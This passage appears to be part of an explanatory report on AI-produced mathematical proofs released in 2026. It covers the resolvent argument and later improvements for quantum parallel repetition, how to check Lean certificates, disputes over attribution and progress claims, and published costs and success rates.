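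The proof therefore replaces the square root of a matrix F with the family F(F + u)⁻¹ for all u > 0, where (F + u)⁻¹ is called a resolvent. For an eigenvalue σ of F, √σ becomes the function σ/(σ + u). The integral of its square over u is σ, so the outcome keeps the same probability. Any fixed strategy involves finitely many eigenvalues, so the players still need only a finite-dimensional state.

With this choice, the average squared change at each step is at most the drop in the entropy function −σ ln σ. For example, suppose F is a single number, the prediction is 0.5, and the next question changes it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The squared distances between the corresponding functions are 0.077 and 0.198, with an average of 0.138. The entropy function is 0.347 at 0.5 and averages 0.163 over 0.9 and 0.1, so it drops by 0.184, which is more than 0.138.

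When we add up the steps, the intermediate entropies cancel. The total squared change is at most −p₀ ln p₀, where p₀ is the probability of the recorded answers before the revealing begins. Adding up over all winning answers in D gives an average of at most

p · (ln(1/p) + |D| ln(|A||B|)).

Rescaling the states to length 1 divides the bound by p, which cancels the factor of p already in it. The average squared distance between the ideal state and either player's description is at most 8η.

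According to the walkthrough, the model first tried the complex powers F^(1/2 + it), averaging over t. These also leave the probabilities unchanged while separating eigenvalues of very different sizes. The resolvent does the same with simpler calculations.

### Playing the single game

The players still have to agree on a history and prepare the state. They choose the history using Holenstein's classical correlated sampling. They share a random list of candidate histories, each with a random height between 0 and 1. Each player takes the first candidate whose height is below the probability they assign to it. The players' distributions are close, so they usually take the same candidate. The probability that they disagree is at most 4√(3η/2), or about 0.5% when η is one millionth.

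For the state, the players use the quantum counterpart from Dinur, Steurer and Vidick. Before the game, they share a large entangled "embezzlement" state. Each player then applies an operation that depends only on their own description, and together they extract approximately the state they want while leaving the rest almost unchanged. The error is proportional to the sixth root of the distance between the descriptions. That distance is of order √η, so the error is of order η^(1/12).

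The players then measure their state as the original strategy would have measured it in the extra copy. If the original strategy had violated the theorem, the players would win with probability above 1 − 5ε/8, which is greater than 1 − ε. For CHSH, they would win more than 90.8% of the time, which exceeds the limit of 85.4%.

The exponent 13 comes mainly from the twelfth root. The twelfth root of η is 0.68 when η = 0.0098, and it falls to 0.01 only when η = 10⁻²⁴. To make the preparation error smaller than ε, η must be below a constant times ε¹². The first step contributes the remaining factor of ε, because D can contain up to 4/ε times as many copies when the required chance of winning is 1 − ε/4.

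### Yuen's response

Yuen, who proved the 2016 theorem, responded to OpenAI's announcement the next day, 2 August 2026, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026). Yuen calls the exponential version a favourite problem and had tried it with GPT-5.5 a month earlier, but the model made little progress.

Yuen had not yet worked through the proof but presumed that it was correct, partly because there was said to be a Lean version. Yuen was pleased that the proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and gets past the limits of that approach, using techniques that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know between them.

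But Yuen could not see why anyone would have thought of the resolvent, or what wider theory would make it an obvious choice. The walkthrough did not help, because it contains "a leap of intuition" at this point. Yuen also criticised the chapter for explaining routine definitions at length but introducing its main idea in the fourth section without comment. A Lean proof does not fix this, because it does not help the reader understand the argument.

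### Better rates

The exponent of ε fell from 13 to 3 within two weeks. Song (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*, proved the bound exp(−Ω(ε³n/(ε + log(|A||B|)))), which matches the power of ε in Holenstein's classical bound. Song keeps OpenAI's argument up to the matching of the states and improves the steps after it.

The older quantum sampling method sorts the coefficients that describe an entangled state into bins by size. Two players with slightly different descriptions may put the same coefficient into different bins. Song's bins overlap, so a small difference between the descriptions causes only a small mismatch. This reduces the preparation error from order η^(1/12) to order η^(1/4), which by itself would give the exponent 5. The final improvement is possible because players using the ideal state almost always win, so a small error in preparing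 it adds less to the chance of losing than the general estimate allows for.

Song also notes that Kempe and Regev had ruled out any exponent below 2, even for unique games with a fixed number of answers. The best exponent for all games is therefore between 2 and 3.

In October, Jain reached the same cubic dependence with a different proof of the matching step. Jain measures how much more the questions reveal about each other and the shared state after the win in D than before. This measure excludes correlations already present in the referee's questions, so it works when the two questions depend on each other. Jain still uses Song's sampling method to prepare the state.

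The table applies the bounds to CHSH. Each rate except the last leaves out an unspecified or very small constant, so the table shows only the effect of the exponent.

| Bound | Rate per copy | CHSH |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ε¹³/(ε + ln(\|A\|\|B\|)) | 9.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Song | ε³/(ε + ln(\|A\|\|B\|)) | 0.0020 |
| Jain | ε³/max(1, log₂(\|A\|\|B\|)) | 0.0016 |
| Exact rate for CHSH | ln(1/ω*) | 0.158 |

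Exact rates are hard to find outside special cases. Kundu and Lalonde (2026), in *Non-local games and communication complexity with noisy entanglement*, studied repeated CHSH when the players share imperfect entangled pairs. Their proof that the chance of winning falls faster than 0.854ⁿ works only when the noise is almost strong enough to destroy the entanglement.

### Winning most of the copies

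A verifier that requires the players to win every copy is too strict if honest players sometimes lose. In CHSH, honest players lose about 15% of the copies even with perfect equipment. The verifier would instead accept players who win at least a certain fraction of the copies. A threshold theorem bounds the probability of winning noticeably more than the expected share, such as 90% of the copies of CHSH.

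According to Jain, OpenAI proved such a theorem for all finite entangled games in a preprint dated 25 September 2026. The chance of winning at least a fraction 1 − ε + δ of the copies falls exponentially, at a rate of order δ⁵/L, where L is max(1, log₂(|A||B|)). Ignoring constants, Jain's rate is larger by a factor of 1/ε², which is about 47 for CHSH. When δ is ε/2, Jain's rate is again proportional to ε³.

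### A proof through anchored games

Anthropic's *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games* proves exponential decay without matching the players' states. It relies on the 2017 theorem for anchored games.

The proof takes any strategy for N copies of the original game and uses it to play M copies of the anchored game, where M is a small fixed fraction of N. In the anchored game, each player's question is blank with probability 3/4, independently of the other's. The players assign the M copies to random positions in the original strategy and replace the blanks with random questions. In some of these positions, the two questions are correlated as the original game requires, and in the others they are independent. Let B be the probability that the questions are correlated this way in a position where at least one of them was blank.

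The players can choose any B from 0 to 0.6. They cannot reach 1, because when only one question is blank, the player who fills it in does not know the other player's question. Their probability of winning is a polynomial in B, and by the anchored theorem it is exponentially small for every B from 0 to 0.6. At B = 1, every pair of questions has the correct distribution, so the polynomial's value there is at least the original strategy's probability of winning all N copies.

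A polynomial that is tiny from 0 to 0.6 can still be large at 1, unless it also stays within moderate limits on a large disc in the complex plane. The proof shows that the polynomial stays within such limits when N is much larger than M, so it must be exponentially small at 1 as well. The original strategy's chance of winning must therefore also be exponentially small.

This proof's bound is weaker than OpenAI's in one respect, because its rate depends on the game's question distribution as well as on ε and the number of answers. But the proof uses complex analysis instead of the resolvent to show that exponential decay for unmodified games already follows from the 2017 theorem.

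## Checking the proofs and the claims made for them

Most readers cannot follow the August proofs or the later papers that confirm and extend them. A Lean certificate gives these readers another way to check a theorem, because a computer checks the proof. They still have to make sure that the computer checked the right theorem.

### How to read a certificate

A Lean file states each theorem before proving it, and the statement is usually short. This one concerns sets of three-bit strings in which any two strings differ in at least two places:

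```
theorem code_bound (C : Finset (Fin 3 → Bool))
    (h : ∀ x ∈ C, ∀ y ∈ C, x ≠ y → 2 ≤ hammingDist x y) :
    C.card ≤ 4
```

The first line introduces C, a finite set of three-bit strings. The second line is the assumption h that any two different strings x and y in C have Hamming distance at least 2. The third line is the conclusion that C has at most four members.

The first check is to compare this statement with the theorem in words. If a paper claims that the largest such set has exactly four members, this statement covers only half of the claim, because it does not include the existence of a set of four.

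A small mistake can also make a statement nearly trivial. Without "x ≠ y →", the assumption would also apply when x and y are the same string. Their distance is then 0, so only the empty set would satisfy the assumption. Lean would accept a proof of the theorem, even though the theorem would not apply to any real code.

The next step is to check the definitions. Here, hammingDist comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's October release where using Mathlib makes checking easy. The formal statement for a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. When a file defines its own terms, the reader has to study those definitions as carefully as the theorem. For example, if a file defined a distance that was always 0, no set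 with two or more strings would satisfy the assumption above.

The third check is to run the command "#print axioms code_bound", which lists every axiom the proof assumes. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. If any step contains a "sorry", the list also includes sorryAx. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the list also reveals any use of native_decide, a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler instead of the kernel.

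The last step is to compile the files, so that the kernel checks the proof on the reader's own machine. This is enough if the files were written in good faith, but a malicious file could run code during compilation or add statements that the kernel never checks. Lean's Comparator tool guards against this. It compiles the submitted proof in isolation, checks that the statement and all the definitions behind it are identical to a trusted copy, inspects the axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. It can also use a second kernel, nanoda, so that the result does not depend on a single program.

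### What OpenAI's repository contains

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the August certificates pass the mechanical checks. The ten main files contain no "sorry", no added axioms and no native_decide, and the accompanying metadata lists only the three standard axioms. Elsewhere in the repository, "sorry" appears only in a folder of challenge files for Comparator.

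One file in the repository lists twelve main results, with the name of each Lean theorem, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. Readers can compare these twelve statements with the manuscript. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents did the review on record at the time of release.

The list is shorter than the manuscript's list of results. OpenAI's abstract covers ten chapters, but three of them have two main results each: binary and spherical codes, circuits and formulas, and two disproved conjectures about graphs. That makes thirteen main results, not counting the theorems on decoding and other lattice distances. One Lean theorem can combine several results, but even if every chapter has a certificate, some theorems may not be covered.

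Comparator cannot settle this, because it only compares a proof with a formal statement that someone else has judged to be right. The challenge files come from the same repository as the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom used a more independent source for their own collection of open problems, taking 50 of its 68 formal statements from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on these problems, reviewed the other 18. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Jason Rute had already called for more thought about how to specify the theorem a Lean proof is supposed to prove.

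### What each statement has to include

For each theorem, some formal statements would look right but prove less than the manuscript claims.

| Theorem | What the formal statement needs | A weaker statement that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Binary codes | Every δ between 0 and 1/2, with a bound strictly below the second MRRW bound | A bound below the first MRRW bound only |
| Spherical codes | Every s between 0 and 1, with an exponent below the cap-optimised one of 1978 | An exponent below the direct one of 1978 only |
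| Permanent, circuits | Every circuit without division, of any depth, for every n from 2¹⁶ | Circuits of limited depth |
| Permanent, formulas | Every n from 32, with and without division | Formulas without division only |
| Closest vector problem | A polynomial-time translation from 3SAT with a gap of n^(1/400) | A translation with no time limit |
| Quantum games | One constant c for all games, with any finite amount of entanglement | A constant that may differ between games |

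The formal statement of the theorem on the closest vector problem must define polynomial time and require the translation from 3SAT to run within it. With no time limit, the translation could try every assignment of the formula, then output a fixed target near a lattice if it found a satisfying assignment and a fixed target far from a lattice if it did not. This would meet every other requirement of the theorem but would not show how hard the problem is.

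In MathWorld's version of the quantum games result, a single constant c is fixed first, and the bound then holds for every game and every number of repetitions. This order matters because if c could differ between games, the bound would still give exponential decay, but the rate could depend on the referee's questions. The manuscript's theorem rules out that dependence.

### An error in the printed proof

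The printed proof and the Lean proof are separate texts, so one can contain a mistake that the other does not. On 3 August 2026, two days after the release, a note reported that the printed proof of a lemma in the quantum chapter had a condition the wrong way round. The note also corrected the proof.

An example from the chapter on codes shows what such a reversal can do. The bound there is

N ≤ (1 − s)/(λ − s) × D/m,

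and it requires λ to be greater than s. For the eight-bit code discussed earlier, s is 0.5, D/m is 254/7 and λ is about 0.569, which gives a cap of about 262 codewords. If a misprint asked for λ to be less than s, a reader might try λ = 0.45 and get a cap of −363. An expert would probably see what the author meant, while a newcomer might lose an afternoon. In Lean, the proof has to show that λ − s is positive before it can divide by it and keep the inequality the same way round, so the reversed condition would stop it.

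The error in the quantum chapter does not invalidate the theorem, because the lemma holds with the repaired proof. The separate proof through anchored games also supports the theorem.

Specialists had little time to catch such errors before publication. Yuen, whose 2016 theorem the quantum chapter builds on, was sent a write-up a couple of days before the announcement but had no time to read it. When OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, it sent the argument to outside mathematicians before publishing it, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper. A certificate is much quicker to produce than such a review, but it does not show whether the printed explanation is right or whether the ideas are new.

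### "No progress for at least a decade"

OpenAI first said the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". It later said each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem", which is the wording Human Progress quotes.

OpenAI changed the wording within about a week. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, which was online by 7 August, mentions the change and describes the new wording as more accurate. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in its statement to the magazine, but it probably made it because mathematicians had objected to the original claim.

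The objections concerned two results outside computer science. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. He called this research misconduct. The proof that non-sofic groups exist combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, argued that these papers show that human researchers had not reached a stalemate.

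The dispute over non-sofic groups is partly about what counts as progress on the "main result". If earlier papers supplied most of the answer to a yes-or-no question, few readers would say that the main result saw no progress until someone answered it, although the phrase can be read that way.

The original claim fits most of the results in theoretical computer science. The exponents for binary and spherical codes had not improved since 1977 and 1978, the bound for formulas dated from 1985, and the hardness factor for the closest vector problem dated from 2003. For circuits, no general bound above order n² was known.

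The claim is weakest for quantum games. Yuen's bound for all games was only about ten years old, and the exponential bound for anchored games came a year later, in 2017. In hindsight, the 2017 bound was a large step towards the answer, because the later proof through anchored games derives exponential decay for all games from it. Before that proof, one could have argued that the bound was not progress on the main question, because it applies only to games that the referee has modified.

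### What the $2,000 covers

The figure of roughly $2,000 covers the tokens needed to find all ten solutions, or about $200 per solution on average. Astra was not yet on sale, so the estimate uses the rates OpenAI charged for its earlier model, Sol. It excludes the cost of training the model, working on the manuscripts and translating the proofs into Lean.

It also leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as writing that "we did try other major problems without success", and that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem. Brown did not say how many other problems OpenAI tried, so nobody outside the company can work out the success rate.

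The missing number could change the cost a great deal. If one attempt in ten succeeded and each attempt cost $200, each solution would have cost $2,000 on average. That would still be cheap for results of this kind, but it is ten times the published figure.

### The October release

OpenAI published a success rate for its next large release. On 6 October 2026, it posted 722 papers on 372 problems from a newer internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced a result for about 9% of them.

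Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved, which is 6% of all the problems attempted. The model solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total including failures was about 32 hours of computing per result.

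| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with results | 10 | 372 |
| Problems tried | More than 10, number not published | About 4,000 |
| Average effort per result | About $200 in tokens | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Failed attempts included in that figure | No | No |
| Results with published prompts | None | 10 |
| Results with Lean certificates | All | 42% |

The October success rate does not apply to August, because both the model and the list of problems were different.

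### Why such announcements are hard to compare

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom list five difficulties in judging what AI systems can do from announcements like these. The first four come from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao:

- Companies announce successes but not failures.
- They often do not disclose the number of attempts or the full cost.
- Outsiders cannot tell how much human experts guided the model.
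- Parts of a solution may already exist in the literature.
- Different models do not work on the same problems under the same conditions.

All five apply to the August release. The certificates show only that the theorems are true, so they do not help with any of the five.

To allow fairer comparisons, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems in advance and gave five models one attempt at each. The models worked without human help or internet access, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra, the public version of the model behind the August results, solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

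The $300 limit is higher than the $200 average that OpenAI reported for its ten solutions, so the low score suggests that selection explains part of August's apparent success. But the test was harder in some ways, because Bloom picked the problems for their difficulty and a model had to write its solution in Lean. A correct argument that it could not formalise counted as a failure. Selection does not make the individual results less important. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the solutions to two of the Erdős problems in the August release as part of a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematics.

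Within days, the mathematician Levent Alpöge made an informal comparison by giving the ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. After 24 hours, he reported that it had solved five, including those from the chapters on the permanent, quantum games and the closest vector problem. He said that only its proof of Ehrhart's conjecture used essentially the same argument as OpenAI's.

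So a model that was already public could have found some of these results earlier. But Alpöge already knew that a model could solve these ten problems, while OpenAI had to find them among many that its model could not solve. Still, OpenAI did not report giving the same problems to Sol. That test would have shown how much of the success was due to Astra and how much to trying the right problems, and thezvi argues that OpenAI should have run it.

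### Who gets the credit

OpenAI names itself as the manuscript's author and credits the mathematical arguments to its model. It argues that listing people as authors when a proof came entirely from an AI system would misrepresent what the system did and what human intellectual work is.

This policy divides the credit between the model and OpenAI's staff, but most of the complaints were about credit for earlier researchers. A language model learns from the mathematical literature and can use an idea without naming its source. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which an international group of mathematicians published in June 2026, lists missing attribution as one of five risks. OpenAI says in its announcement that it respects the declaration's signers.

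The manuscript does credit some recent work by others. The chapter on Connes's conjecture mentions an independent counterexample by Shuoxing Zhou, who had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the repository acknowledges two earlier Lean projects on sphere packing. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute ideas correctly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. Miller complained about the paper itself. OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week.

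For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and published rules for revising and citing the papers. It also promised better citations in future releases.
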